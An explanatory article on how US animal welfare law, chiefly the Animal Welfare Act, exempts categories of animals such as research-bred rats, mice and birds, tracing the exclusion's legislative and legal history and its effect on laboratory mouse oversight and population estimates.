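# Legal exemptions that leave categories of animals without welfare protection

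## How does a law leave an animal out?

Animal welfare laws set minimum standards for how people keep, handle, transport, use and kill animals, but few protect every animal. The main federal animal welfare statute in the United States, the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, governs the housing of laboratory hamsters but not laboratory mice, and it does not protect broiler chickens or trout at all. An exemption is any provision, or any gap in a definition, that leaves a category of animals outside a welfare law.

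The US Act puts duties on certain trades. According to the National Agricultural Library's *Animal Welfare Act* page, it requires minimum care for certain animals that people breed for sale, use in research or teaching, ship commercially or put on show. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) enforces it through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). USDA's guide for businesses, *Licensing and Registration Under the Animal Welfare Act* (1992, last revised 2023), lists the areas the standards cover, including space, food and water, sanitation, ventilation, veterinary care and handling in transit. Research facilities must also give pain-relieving drugs unless they have a scientific reason to withhold them, and must report each year how many regulated animals they housed or used.

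All of these duties apply only to "animals" as Congress defined the word. The Act sets no minimum cage size for a creature outside that definition, and the annual count omits it, though other rules may cover it. A legislator can therefore exclude rats by changing the definition, without amending the provisions on cages and painkillers.

Welfare laws usually define "animal" without following the evidence about which creatures are sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. The federal definition sorts animals by species, body temperature and use, and excludes some without any finding that they feel nothing. The regulations under the Act do address pain. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (1977), last amended in 2023, defines a "painful procedure" as one that would reasonably be expected to cause a human being more than slight or momentary pain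 or distress, a test that would give the same result for a hamster and a rat.

APHIS's *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023) set the first federal welfare standards specific to birds. In the rule, the agency had to describe a research bird as an animal that falls outside the definition of "animal", and it acknowledged the "apparent irony" in a footnote. APHIS did base one of the rule's exclusions on evidence about welfare. It considered covering live eggs but decided against it because it lacked the data to tell, for each species, at what stage of development human handling starts to matter to the embryo. It excluded falconry for other reasons: the sport's agrarian history, the permits that falconers already need, and its absence from the uses that Congress listed.

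### Welfare statutes, cruelty statutes and legal personhood

A welfare statute such as the US Act regulates in advance. An applicant for a licence has to pass an inspection before opening, with up to three attempts in 60 days, and inspectors then visit unannounced. A cruelty statute is a criminal law that forbids people to torture or neglect an animal. Police and prosecutors enforce it, normally after the harm has happened. In the United States most cruelty law is state law. The two kinds of law overlap somewhat, since the US Act also bans organised animal fighting, with criminal penalties.

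An animal exempt from one kind of law may still be covered by another. USDA has no authority over farm animals raised for food or fibre, and the National Agricultural Library directs people with concerns about them to state and local authorities. Whether a state cruelty statute protects a particular hen depends on that statute's exemptions.

Stronger enforcement of a welfare law doesn't protect animals that the law's definition excludes. Mondaq's *Federal Agencies Ordered To Prioritize Animal Welfare Enforcement*, a commentary for regulated businesses, describes a recent joint effort by USDA, the Justice Department and two other departments to increase inspections and prosecutions under the US Act. The effort creates no new legal obligations, so it doesn't extend the Act to animals it leaves out.

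Legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights or bear duties, is different from protection under a welfare statute. The section of the US Act that defines "animal" also defines "person" to include individuals, partnerships, corporations, trusts and estates. The Act therefore counts a corporation, which feels nothing, as a person, but not a dog, which it protects by name. Its duties fall on persons. Protection under a welfare statute does not give the dog standing to sue or rights of its own, and someone can argue for better protection for dogs without arguing that they should be persons.

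### Five ways to draft an exemption

The simplest technique is the closed list, a definition that protects only the animals it names. *Laboratory Animals*, a guide to the history of the Animal Welfare Act by the law librarian Deborah Paulus-Jagric, quotes the 1966 text, which defined "animal" as "live dogs, cats, monkeys (nonhuman primate mammals), guinea pigs, hamsters, and rabbits". This excluded rats, pigs, parrots and all other animals without Congress having to mention them or give a reason. Such exemptions are easy to overlook because no clause states them.

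A definitional exclusion is more open. Here the drafter starts from a broad meaning of "animal" and then subtracts from it. The current definition, section 2132(g) in the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture*, begins with the six kinds from 1966 and adds "such other warm-blooded animal" as people use for research, testing, experimentation or exhibition, or as a pet. Then come three subtractions:

- birds, "rats of the genus Rattus, and mice of the genus Mus", if they are "bred for use in research";
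- "horses not used for research purposes";
- other farm animals, such as livestock and poultry, "used or intended for use as food or fiber", or in work to improve nutrition, breeding, management or production.

Even the broad part of the definition covers only "warm-blooded" animals, which excludes fish, reptiles and amphibians without naming them, much as the closed list once excluded rats.

A use-based exemption depends on the purpose for which someone keeps the animal. Minnesota Statutes' *Farm Animals Excluded* (2023), a clause that dates from 1983, exempts the care of a farm animal "used for food or other products or any other agricultural use" from sections 346.35 to 346.44 of the state's code. The exemption covers only those sections, so other Minnesota law may still apply to the same animal. The phrase "any other agricultural use" is so broad that it probably includes every working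 farm animal.

The federal exclusion of farm animals also depends on use, so the Act can cover some members of a species and not others. USDA gives the development of an artificial human heart in calves as an example of regulated research. The Act does not cover a calf in a study of feed efficiency or a calf on its way to slaughter. Congress has named rabbits in the Act's definition of "animal" since 1966, but the regulations treat a rabbit as a farm animal, and therefore exclude it, when its keeper uses it solely for meat or fur.

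A customary-practice exemption removes an industry's usual practices from the scope of a cruelty law. It need not name a species or describe a practice, because the test is what the industry ordinarily does, and the industry can change that without new legislation. Such exemptions appear mainly in state cruelty statutes and apply mainly to farming. The federal bird standards of 2023 contain a much milder version, in which APHIS allows exceptions to the daily feeding requirement for "normal fasts, or other professionally accepted practices". This loosens one duty towards birds that the Act still protects.

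Finally, a legislature can leave the decision to an agency. In 1970 Congress extended the Act beyond its closed list to other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture "may determine" are used for research, exhibition or as pets. USDA read this as a power to choose which animals to cover. In a notice in the Federal Register (1999), it explained that the Secretary had used "discretionary authority" to exclude all birds and the most common laboratory rats and mice. On a narrower reading, the Secretary could decide only whether an animal was in fact used in these ways, and the Act would have covered rats at once. Animal welfare groups fought USDA's reading in court, and in 2002 Congress wrote an exclusion for research-bred rats, mice and birds into the statute.

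Who made an exemption determines who can undo it. An older edition of USDA's licensing guide listed businesses that used only fish and other cold-blooded animals as exempt "by law", and those that used only rats, mice or birds as exempt "by regulation". The department could have ended the second exemption with a new rule, but ending the first would have taken an act of Congress. Since 2002, ending the exemption for rats, mice and birds bred for research would also take an act of Congress.

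An agency with discretion can also leave animals out by delaying standards. The 2002 amendment brought birds from outside the laboratory, such as a dealer's parrots, within the Act's definition of "animal", but USDA issued no standards for birds until 2023, after animal welfare organisations had sued and a court had set deadlines.

### Four mice

The house mouse, *Mus musculus*, shows how these words work together. Mice bred for a laboratory, trapped in a barn by a researcher, kept as pets, or raised to feed to snakes do not differ in what they can feel. The US Act counts the trapped mouse and the pet as "animals", but not the mouse bred for a laboratory or the one raised as snake food.

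Section 2132(g) does not count the laboratory mouse as an "animal", because its first exclusion covers mice that belong to the genus *Mus* and were bred for use in research. A mouse must meet both conditions to be excluded. A spiny mouse from the same supplier would count because, despite its name, it belongs to another genus (*Acomys*), and a hamster would count because Congress named hamsters in the definition.

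A wild mouse from a barn counts as an "animal" because the exclusion covers only mice that were "bred" for the laboratory. USDA confirmed in 1989, in a passage that Paulus-Jagric quotes, that its definition covered wild rats and mice but not laboratory-bred ones. However, a researcher who only observes mice where they live is conducting a "field study", and an institution that conducts only field studies need not register. A study does not qualify as a field study if it harms the animals, involves an invasive procedure or materially alters their behaviour.

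Suppose the barn mouse has a litter in the laboratory and the researcher uses the pups. On the wording of the regulations, the Act covers the mother but not the pups. Under the definition APHIS adopted in 2023, "bred for use in research" covers any animal bred in captivity and used in a study, test or class. APHIS explained that the captive-hatched offspring of wild birds would therefore lose coverage once a laboratory used them. Although the agency was discussing birds, its definition refers to "an animal" and isn't limited to birds, so the same rule should apply to mice.

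A pet mouse is also an "animal", because it is warm-blooded, it is used "as a pet", and the research exclusion doesn't apply to it. The regulations support this indirectly. The definition of "pet animal" doesn't mention mice, but it lists only examples, and the definition of "retail pet store" includes mice among the animals that shops sell as pets. In its 2004 notice *Regulations and Standards for Birds, Rats, and Mice*, APHIS treated rats and mice "sold as pets at the wholesale level" as covered and subject to its general standards for warm-blooded animals.

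The Act gives pet mice very little protection in practice. It regulates dealers, exhibitors, carriers and laboratories, not pet owners. A shop that sells pet mice is probably exempt too, because a retail pet store that sells face to face needs no licence. A shop normally loses that exemption if it also sells wholesale, but the Code of Federal Regulations makes an exception for rats and mice. Breeders with four or fewer breeding females are also exempt. That leaves larger wholesalers, carriers and some exhibitors. According to APHIS's *Questions and Answers* (2011), fewer than 100 facilities kept only rats and mice for covered uses and were not already inspected by the agency.

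A child's pet mouse would presumably also stop being an "animal" under the Act if a laboratory used it, because the same definition applies to mice and birds. A commenter on the bird rule asked about zebra finches that a breeder raised for the pet trade and a university then bought. APHIS answered that such birds leave the Act's coverage when the laboratory uses them, regardless of what the breeder intended. It had first proposed a test that considered intended use, but dropped it partly because a breeder could claim to be supplying laboratories, then sell to pet owners and escape regulation altogether. The revised test prevents this, but it strains the phrase "bred for use in research" by including animals that nobody bred for research.

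A mouse bred to feed a snake is not an "animal" either, but the exclusion for laboratory mice doesn't apply because it isn't a research mouse. APHIS said in a 2011 factsheet that rats and mice bred "for use as animal food" are exempt, without identifying the words that exempt them. The exemption probably comes from the list of uses in the main part of the definition. A mouse counts only if it is used, or intended for use, for research, teaching, testing, experimentation or exhibition, or as a pet, and feeding a python is none of those. APHIS reasoned the same way about falconry in 2023. The farm-animal exclusion also refers to food, but it is a weaker ground and isn't needed if the list of uses already leaves the mouse out. The regulations define farm animals as cattle, sheep, poultry and the like, plus "animals such as" rabbits and mink when people use them only for meat or fur, and a mouse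 would be a stretch to include.

The pet trade tends to describe the exemption as broader than the legal text allows. Pet Advocacy Network's *Feeder Rodent Best Management Practices* (2022), a trade body's guidance for breeders, states that rats and mice, unlike other rodents, are not governed by the Act. That is true of the feeder mice and rats the guidance covers, but not of a mouse from a barn or a feeder mouse that a customer decides to keep as a pet.

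## Why does the US Animal Welfare Act exclude rats, mice and birds bred for research?

The exclusion began as a by-product of a law about stolen pets. USDA made it a deliberate policy in 1971. Congress wrote the exclusion into the Animal Welfare Act in 2002, less than two years after the department had settled a lawsuit by promising to end it. The department and the senator who sponsored the 2002 amendment cited money, staff and paperwork as reasons, and neither argued that rats cannot feel pain.

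### A law about stolen dogs

In February 1966 *Life* magazine published photographs of a raid on a Maryland dog dealer and reported that laboratories needed almost two million dogs a year. Thieves were taking pets to meet the demand. Paulus-Jagric counts 82 bills on animals and research in the Congress of 1965–66, and one House member said the Agriculture Committee had received more than 30,000 letters and cards.

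Congress had two aims in passing the resulting statute, according to *The Animal Welfare Act*, a history by Cohen, a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service. It wanted to stop dealers from selling stolen dogs and cats to laboratories, and to set minimum standards for six kinds of animals held by dealers and researchers. The committee reports do not explain why Congress chose those six. Concern about pets explains the dogs and cats but hardly the monkeys. Some rival bills before Congress were broader, covering every vertebrate in federally financed research.

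In 1970, several representatives praised the extension of the Act to other warm-blooded animals. The House Agriculture Committee wrote in its report on the bill that the definition covered all warm-blooded animals the Secretary designated, "with only limited and specifically defined exceptions". It expected the Secretary to designate more species "as permitted by available funds and manpower".

Both sides could use that last phrase. It supports USDA in that the committee foresaw a gradual process that depended on the budget. But the committee expected the department to add species over time, and leaving out most of the animals in American laboratories hardly seems a limited exception. An Under Secretary of Agriculture had already written to the committee about an earlier version of the bill, worried about the extra species and suggesting that the Department of Health, Education and Welfare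 run the programme instead.

Cohen argues that the statute's wording never gave USDA a plausible case. He takes the narrower reading of "may determine", which left the Secretary no choice about rats, since nobody doubted that laboratories used them. USDA said in 1989 that it had no authority to exclude guinea pigs and hamsters because Congress had named them, which implied that it could exclude rodents Congress had not named. Cohen replies that the names were left over from 1966, when the Act covered only the listed animals. His textual argument is stronger, though the committee's reference to animals "designated by the Secretary" gives USDA's reading more support than he allows.

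### The regulation of 1971

The extension took effect on 24 December 1971. On the same day, USDA issued regulations that covered "any other warmblooded animal" but excluded birds, rats and mice.

The department's reasons at the time are probably lost. It had received comments from 352 people, but its published explanation did not discuss those about the definition. When Paulus-Jagric asked for the comments in 2004, an APHIS official told her the archive had most likely destroyed them in 1991.

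When USDA had to defend the exclusion in court two decades later, it said it had considered the number of animals, the resources available and the approximate cost of regulation. Cohen is sceptical, because the department had not been asking for the money. For the 1985 fiscal year it requested $3.65 million for animal welfare, and Congress insisted on keeping the previous year's $4.86 million. A department that wanted to cover more animals would not normally ask for a smaller budget, though this doesn't prove that USDA could have afforded to inspect every rat colony in the country.

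The definition mattered more after 1985, when Congress required researchers to minimise pain and to consider alternatives to painful procedures. APHIS proposed regulations to carry out the new law in 1987, and more than 1,000 people wrote to ask it to include rats, mice and birds. It refused in 1989, saying that it had the authority to regulate them and was considering standards, but that writing those standards would delay the other regulations.

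The final rule of August 1989 clarified that the exclusion of common rats and mice covered only those "bred for use in research", so wild ones remained within the Act's definition of "animal". The rule still excluded all birds, whether wild or bred for research.

### Who could sue on behalf of a rat?

The Animal Legal Defense Fund, an advocacy group of lawyers, and the Humane Society of the United States sued the USDA after it rejected a petition to change the rule. Their main difficulty was standing, which requires a plaintiff in a US federal court to show a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. The organisations therefore brought two individuals into the case: Patricia Knowles, a psychobiologist who worked with rats and mice, and William Strauss, a lawyer who sat on a research facility's animal oversight committee.

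The federal district court in Washington, D.C. allowed a challenge to the exclusion to proceed in *ALDF v. Yeutter* (1991). In *ALDF v. Madigan* (1992), it ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that the exclusion violated the Act and was "arbitrary and capricious", the standard phrase in American administrative law for an agency decision without adequate justification.

The judge was unimpressed by the argument about cost and wrote, in a passage that Cohen quotes, that USDA could add the animals to the definition without spending much, because researchers would then know they were legally accountable for these animals even if no inspector ever came. In the judge's view, leaving the animals out signaled to researchers that they could keep them in cruel conditions with the government's approval. This is a good answer to the claim that USDA could not afford to change the definition, but a weaker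 one to the question of what it would then cost to enforce the standards.

USDA appealed, and in *ALDF v. Espy* (1994) the appeals court threw out the ruling and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. It held that none of the plaintiffs could show both the kind of injury the Constitution requires and a statutory right to have a court review the rule. No appeals court ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful before Congress changed the statute.

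The obstacle eased four years later with *ALDF v. Glickman* (1998). Marc Jurnove, an activist on Long Island, had objected to how a local game farm kept its primates, including a chimpanzee, and he and ALDF challenged the federal standards for primate care. The full appeals court in Washington held that a person who sees animals in inhumane conditions can suffer an injury to an "aesthetic interest" and can sue over it. The same reasoning applied to someone who had seen laboratory rats in such conditions.

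### The petition, the lawsuit and the settlement

In April 1998 the Alternatives Research and Development Foundation (ARDF), a group that promotes replacements for animal experiments, and others petitioned USDA to remove the exclusion. In the 1985 amendments to the Act, Congress had told researchers to look for alternatives to painful procedures, and the petitioners argued that this instruction made little sense if it did not apply to most of the animals used in research. They cited a 1986 estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that rats and mice made up 12 to 15 million of the 17 to 22 million or more animals in American research.

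USDA published the petition for comment in January 1999, along with remarks about how much granting it would cost. A lawyer for ARDF told *Science* that the remarks suggested a refusal was coming. ARDF sued on 10 March, before the comment period ended.

USDA argued that the suit was premature. The judge disagreed in June 2000, because USDA had declined to regulate these animals since 1970 and there was no point in making the plaintiffs wait to see "if history will repeat itself". The judge also found that the plaintiffs had standing, relying on the chimpanzee case, and refused to dismiss the suit. USDA faced a trial on the merits and considered defeat "a very real possibility". It settled in late September 2000, agreeing to grant the petition, to propose and finish a rule covering rats, mice and birds within a reasonable time, and to pay part of the plaintiffs' legal fees.

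### Congress blocks the rule

The settlement alarmed the organisations whose members would have to comply. The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), which lobbies for institutions that use animals in research, and Johns Hopkins University both tried to join the lawsuit, according to *The Exclusion of Mice, Rats, and Birds* (2017) by the American Anti-Vivisection Society, ARDF's parent group. The district court denied NABR's request, and the appeals court upheld that decision in 2001. The associations of American medical colleges and universities and the main federation of experimental biologists also opposed the settlement.

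They had more success with Congress. *Science* reported that the coalition enlisted Wallace Conerly, dean of the University of Mississippi Medical Center, who telephoned Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi, chairman of the subcommittee on agricultural spending. A clause in the agriculture appropriations act that President Clinton signed on 28 October 2000 then barred USDA from spending any of that year's money on changing the definition of "animal". Paulus-Jagric could not confirm Cochran's role from official documents, which show the same wording first in a bill by Representative Joe Skeen of New Mexico. *Farm Bill amended to remove lab rats, mice, & birds* (2002), a report in the animal protection newspaper Animal People, agrees with *Science* that Cochran was behind the clause and adds that he acted at NABR's request.

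A spending clause of this kind does not change the underlying statute and expires with the budget year. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Regulation of laboratory rats, mice, and birds held up another year* explains that the next year's version was looser, allowing USDA to collect public comments on a proposed rule but not to issue a final one. That restriction ran until 30 September 2002. Unless Congress acted again, USDA would then have been free to carry out the settlement, and the plaintiffs could have gone back to court if it didn't. For a lasting solution, the laboratories needed Congress to amend the Act.

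### Senator Helms's amendment

Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina in his last year in the Senate, proposed that change on 12 February 2002 as an amendment to the Farm Bill, a periodic law on agricultural subsidies. He said the amendment would settle the matter "once and for all" and protect medical research from "regulatory shenanigans" at USDA, which he said animal rights groups had worn down with lawsuits and petitions (Congressional Record, 2002).

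Helms argued that the exclusion reflected what Congress had intended and what USDA had done for more than thirty years. He said the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health's laboratory animal office already regulated 90 per cent of the rats, mice and birds in research. He also said the new reporting and paperwork would cost researchers up to $280 million a year and take them away from work on breast cancer, cystic fibrosis, heart disease and diabetes. Finally, he argued that a mouse was better off in a clean laboratory cage than eaten by a python, and cited a newspaper report that breeders raised more than ten times as many rodents to feed reptiles as laboratories used.

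He was right about USDA's practice, but most of the evidence suggests that Congress intended the Act to cover these animals. Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, wrote to ARDF in 2001 that the Act "was meant to include birds, mice, and rats", though a letter written so long after the event is weaker evidence than the 1970 committee report. The python comparison is accurate in that feeder mice die worse deaths than many laboratory mice and the Act does not protect them, but that could equally be a reason to protect feeder mice.

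Helms spoke on 12 February, and Animal People reported that the Senate approved his amendment by voice vote late that day. *Amendment Could Deny Protections to Birds, Mice, and Rats*, a notice that drew on the Humane Society, dates the vote to 15 February. That cannot be right, because the Associated Press' *Senate Passes Farm Subsidies Bill* (2002) reported that the Senate had passed the whole bill on 13 February, by 58 votes to 40.

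Discover's *Congress Suspends Animal Rights for Rats, Mice and Birds* pointed out that nobody can say which senators supported the amendment, because a voice vote does not record names. Opponents complained in a release on U.S. Newswire that there had been no hearings and that only a few members had taken part. Their complaint is fair, as Cohen also found no floor debate and no committee report on the amendment. But Helms does not seem to have been avoiding a recorded vote. He asked for one on the floor, but too few senators seconded him, and he left saying he had been assured that there would be one. The idea was also not quite as sudden as the critics claimed, since Paulus-Jagric found that he had filed amendments on the subject in December 2001.

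The House version of the Farm Bill had no such provision, but the committee that reconciled the two versions kept it. The House approved the result by 280 votes to 141, according to AAVS and ARDF's *Congress Finalizes Legislation Jeopardizing Future Animal Research, Says AAVS, ARDF* (2002), and the bill became law on 13 May 2002. USDA had never protected laboratory rats and mice, so the amendment cancelled only the protection that the agency had promised in the settlement.

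### Would it have cost too much?

In 1990, USDA estimated that ending the exclusion would require inspectors to visit about 2,324 more research sites, on top of the 2,410 it already regulated. This would cost at least $3.5 million a year in 1990 dollars, or about $1,500 per new site. The total was small for the federal government but came to roughly a third of the budget of APHIS's animal care programme.

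These figures cover the government's inspection costs, but not what laboratories would have paid for extra records, staff, veterinary care or cages. The study therefore doesn't refute Helms's $280 million claim, which was about the burden on researchers.

Helms gave no source for his figure beyond "it is estimated". It comes to about $59,000 a year for each of the 4,734 sites in the 1990 study, enough for perhaps one full-time administrator at each, or about $120,000 if divided among the new sites alone. Large universities with tens of thousands of mice might well have spent that much, but it is harder to believe as an average, particularly since Helms also claimed that 90 per cent of the animals were already under federal regulation. If laboratories were already meeting equivalent standards for nine animals in ten, most of the extra cost would have to come from reporting the same care to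 a second agency. USDA and the National Institutes of Health could presumably have reduced that cost by accepting the same paperwork.

The research lobby's strongest argument is that covering these animals would duplicate existing oversight. The institutions that NABR and its allies were defending already had oversight committees, and those that took federal research money had to follow the government's rules on vertebrate animals. USDA said in 1999 that the "vast majority" of these rats, mice and birds already had certain protections. From a laboratory's point of view, a second regulator would add inspections and forms without obviously improving the animals' care. Cohen notes, however, that the agencies behind the existing rules rely mainly on written assurances from the institutions and, unlike APHIS, do not inspect regularly.

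Johns Hopkins had an unusually large stake in the exclusion. In 2002 its laboratories held 55,285 animals, of which 54,238 were rats and mice, according to Animal People's *Rats, mice, birds amendment, Jesse Helms & Johns Hopkins* (2002). The Act therefore covered at most about 2 per cent of them. The university also houses the Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing, which funds research into replacing animals in product tests. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in December 2001 that the centre had opposed tighter federal regulation of laboratory rodents as too costly. However, AAVS lists academics at the centre among the supporters of coverage, so its staff may have disagreed with one another.

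Events that spring cast doubt on the claim that existing oversight was enough. In April 2002 the *Sun* described overcrowding and other shortcomings in animal care at Johns Hopkins, which was already building a $30 million rodent complex to address them. On the same day the campaign group PETA released undercover video from the University of North Carolina that it said showed technicians handling and killing rats and mice inhumanely. Two cases cannot establish how common such problems were in American laboratories, and PETA was campaigning against the Helms amendment when it released the video. But both institutions were major research universities of the kind that the existing rules were supposed to cover.

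### The petitioners' reply

The petitioners denied that NABR spoke for science as a whole. AAVS names three professional bodies that supported coverage, including the American Association for Laboratory Animal Science and AAALAC International, which accredits animal facilities. Colgate-Palmolive and Procter & Gamble also supported it. In a 1999 survey by Scott Plous and Harold Herzog of animal oversight committee members at 50 institutions, more than 73 per cent of respondents wanted the Act to include rats and mice, and 69 per cent wanted it to include pigeons.

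The survey is probably the best evidence on this side. Committee members knew the regulations and would have had to do much of the extra work, so they had reason to take the burden seriously. But the survey doesn't show what researchers in general thought, since people who review experiments may be more favourable to regulation than people who run them. Committee members also might not have known how much new cages would cost.

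ARDF also argued that the exclusion limits information about the use of mice, because the annual count under the Act omits them. In 1997 ARDF petitioned the National Institutes of Health over the production of monoclonal antibodies, proteins that researchers once routinely grew in the abdomens of live mice. The agency later told its grantees to produce the antibodies without animals unless they had a scientific reason for using animals. ARDF estimated that the old method had used a million mice a year in the United States. AAVS points out that the change may have spared many mice, but that nobody can measure how many without reporting.

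### What happened after 2002

A second Helms amendment, which also became law, ordered a study of the effects of bringing rats, mice and birds under the Act. The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, had a year to estimate how many of these animals laboratories used, how many were already covered by other rules, what compliance would cost breeders and laboratories, and how much more money APHIS would need. It was also to recommend ways to reduce the burden. The estimates might have settled the dispute about cost, because anyone checking the $280 million figure would need them.

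The study does not exist. Paulus-Jagric searched for it in 2004, then wrote to Joanne Zurlo, who directed the laboratory animal institute at the National Academies. Zurlo explained that Congress had ordered the study without funding it. The Academies asked the National Institutes of Health and USDA for the money but did not get it. The agencies then decided the study was unnecessary because the same Farm Bill had already excluded the animals. The instruction to write it remained in the notes to the U.S. Code.

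For birds outside the laboratory, the amendment had the opposite effect from the one its sponsor described. USDA's old regulation excluded birds, then rats and mice "bred for use in research". Because there was no comma before "bred", the phrase applied only to the rodents, and all birds were excluded. Helms's text, as printed in the Congressional Record, had no comma there either, but somebody added one before the bill became law. The comma made the phrase apply to birds too, so only birds bred for research were excluded and other birds came under the Act.

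In June 2004, APHIS changed its regulation to match the statute and, on the same day, asked the public what standards birds should have. It extended the comment deadline to November, and its December agenda listed the date of a proposed rule as "To Be Determined". APHIS issued standards for birds in the pet trade and on exhibition only in 2023, under court deadlines and nearly nineteen years after first asking the public. The standards do not cover birds bred for research, which the statute excludes.

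Opponents of the exclusion, which remains in the Act, have therefore had to go back to Congress. On 20 December 2012 a member of the House introduced H.R. 6693, which the Congressional Record's index describes as a bill to protect birds, rats and mice. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. By 2017 Sue Leary, the president of both AAVS and ARDF, was proposing more modest steps, starting with a voluntary scheme in which laboratories would report their animal numbers to a federal agency. She still wanted the Act to cover every vertebrate eventually, but suggested that a working group first assess the scientific support and political obstacles.

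## What difference does the exclusion make to a laboratory mouse?

A laboratory mouse in the United States gets most of its legal protection from the conditions on research grants, so the amount depends on who is paying for the experiment. Two mice of the same strain, from the same breeder, can have the same operation with different legal protection. The conditions on National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants would cover a mouse at a university with NIH funding, but not one at a biotechnology company that has never taken federal money.

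### The university's mouse

The university has to follow the Public Health Service's Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals (PHS Policy), which applies to any live vertebrate in research funded by the Service's agencies, including NIH. NIH's Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) administers the policy. Before the university can spend grant money on animals, it must give OLAW a written Assurance that describes its animal programme and commits the university to the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the National Research Council's manual of standards.

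An institutional animal care and use committee reviews the experiment before it starts. The university appoints at least five members, including a veterinarian, a scientist with experience of animal research, someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the university. The members are largely colleagues of the researchers whose work they review. The committee can refuse a proposal or insist on changes, and it inspects the animal rooms every six months. Government veterinarians do not routinely visit. If the university also keeps hamsters, a USDA inspector will check on them but has no authority over the mice.

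The principles behind the policy call for anaesthesia, sedation or pain relief when a procedure may cause more than slight or momentary pain, unless there is a scientific reason not to provide it. Carbone and Austin (2016), in *Pain and Laboratory Animals*, point out that neither the *Guide* nor the US Animal Welfare Act states plainly that every animal recovering from major surgery should get painkillers, or what would justify withholding them. This leaves much to the committees, which vary greatly in what they ask of researchers. Being covered by the Act gives a hamster little more assurance of pain relief than a mouse has.

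The university reports its mouse numbers to OLAW every four years, as an average daily inventory. According to *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (Carbone, 2021), an institution may count animals, count occupied cages or estimate one from the other, and need not state which it did. NIH will release an individual institution's figures under a freedom of information request, but it does not total the figures across institutions. The university must also tell OLAW promptly about serious or continuing breaches.

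OLAW cannot fine the university, but it can withdraw its approval of the Assurance, which would cut off the Service's funding for the university's animal research. Universities take that threat seriously. When a new edition of the *Guide* seemed to require more space for breeding mice, Johns Hopkins estimated that it would need at least $300,000 worth of extra cages, plus staff to wash them, according to Michigan Public's *Labs size up new guidelines for rodent cages* (2012). But stopping a medical school's grants over one neglected cage would be out of proportion, so OLAW has good reason to settle for a promise to improve.

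The policy's coverage also depends on who funds the research. A mouse in a privately funded project at the same university may not be covered, unless the university has chosen to apply one standard to all its animals.

### The company's mouse

If the company uses only mice bred for research, it does not have to register with USDA, and if it has no federal grants, it has no obligations to OLAW either. No federal animal welfare law then requires it to set up a committee, admit an inspector, count its mice or give them painkillers. State cruelty law may apply, though many states exempt research. A company that submits safety data on a new drug to the Food and Drug Administration must follow "good laboratory practice" rules, which require written procedures for housing, feeding and handling animals. These rules are mainly meant to make the data reliable. They don't require pain relief or apply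 to early exploratory experiments.

If the company also kept guinea pigs, it would have to register, appoint a committee and admit inspectors, but only for the guinea pigs.

Companies can accept stricter standards voluntarily. AAALAC International, a private non-profit body, accredits animal programmes that meet its standards, which rest largely on the *Guide*. It sends a team to visit every three years. An accredited company will have a committee and a veterinarian much like the university's. AAALAC's only sanction for a breach is to withdraw accreditation, which the company never legally needed. It keeps its findings confidential, and Carbone confirmed that it releases neither individual institutions' animal numbers nor totals.

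Some private laboratories go further than the law requires. Noble Life Sciences, a contract laboratory in Maryland, carried out the rat experiments for a malaria vaccine. According to *Preclinical development of a stabilized RH5 virus-like particle vaccine*, that work complied with the PHS Policy, AAALAC accreditation standards and the regulations under the US Act, although those regulations did not cover the rats.

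Nobody knows how many rodents are in the same position as the mouse at the unaccredited company. If Senator Helms's figure of 90 per cent under federal regulation were true of laboratory rodents today, the remaining tenth would be between about 2.5 million and 11 million animals a year, depending on which estimate of the total is used.

### How many rats and mice do laboratories use?

USDA's official figures include only animals covered by the Act. APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2025) gives a total of 775,297 for the 2024 fiscal year, including 125,089 that laboratories held but did not use. The total also includes 888 house mice and four Norway rats, presumably caught in the wild. For 2025, the National Anti-Vivisection Society (NAVS), a campaign group, counted 830,136 animals, 2.5 per cent fewer than the year before. *First Look* (2026), by another campaign group, Rise for Animals, found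 a fall of roughly 3.5 per cent, excluding fish. Both groups' totals are higher than the official ones, perhaps because APHIS excludes farm animals and species outside the Act that USDA's own research stations report.

The best-known estimate for rats and mice comes from Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian who spent 18 years preparing animal-use reports for one of the universities in his sample. He asked the 30 institutions with the most NIH funding for the rodent figures in their annual reports to AAALAC. Eleven public universities supplied them in response to public records requests, and five other institutions volunteered theirs. The 16 institutions had used 5,560,824 rats and mice and had reported 39,024 covered mammals to USDA, or about 142 rodents for every covered mammal. Carbone assumed that the same ratio held nationally and applied it to USDA's 2017–18 total of 780,070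 covered mammals, which gave him 111.5 million rats and mice a year. If they underwent painful procedures as often as covered animals did, about 44.5 million were in potentially painful experiments.

This method is very sensitive to small differences in the rodents' share of the sample. Rodents made up 99.3 per cent of the mammals, and Carbone notes that 99.6 per cent would raise the national total to 195 million. The ratios in his table produce an even wider range than he gives. One university had about 40 rodents for every covered mammal, which would put the national total at 31 million, and another had about 835, which would put it at about 650 million.

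Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021) criticised the sample in *#FactCheckNeeded*, written on behalf of Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research. The 16 institutions were fewer than 2 per cent of those registered with USDA, and none was a private company. Yet by the critics' count, seven private facilities held over a quarter of all covered animals in 2018. A firm that tests veterinary medicines might keep many guinea pigs and few mice, but Carbone's method would still attribute 142 rodents to it for each guinea pig.

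German figures that Carbone himself cites suggest that they are partly right. Rats and mice made up 97.9 per cent of the mammals in German basic research in 2018, or about 47 for each mammal of another species. In regulatory testing and routine production they made up only 76.3 per cent, or about three for each mammal of another species. Still, the seven facilities cannot explain the whole disagreement. If they had no rodents and Carbone's ratio held everywhere else, the total would still be above 80 million.

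Other estimates are much lower. The Merck Veterinary Manual gives 25 to 30 million rats and mice a year, a 2023 figure from research oversight and animal welfare organisations. *Fracture Healing Research* gives 11 to 23 million research animals of all kinds. According to EARA's *US rodent numbers row*, the research lobby group NABR called Carbone's number a huge overestimate.

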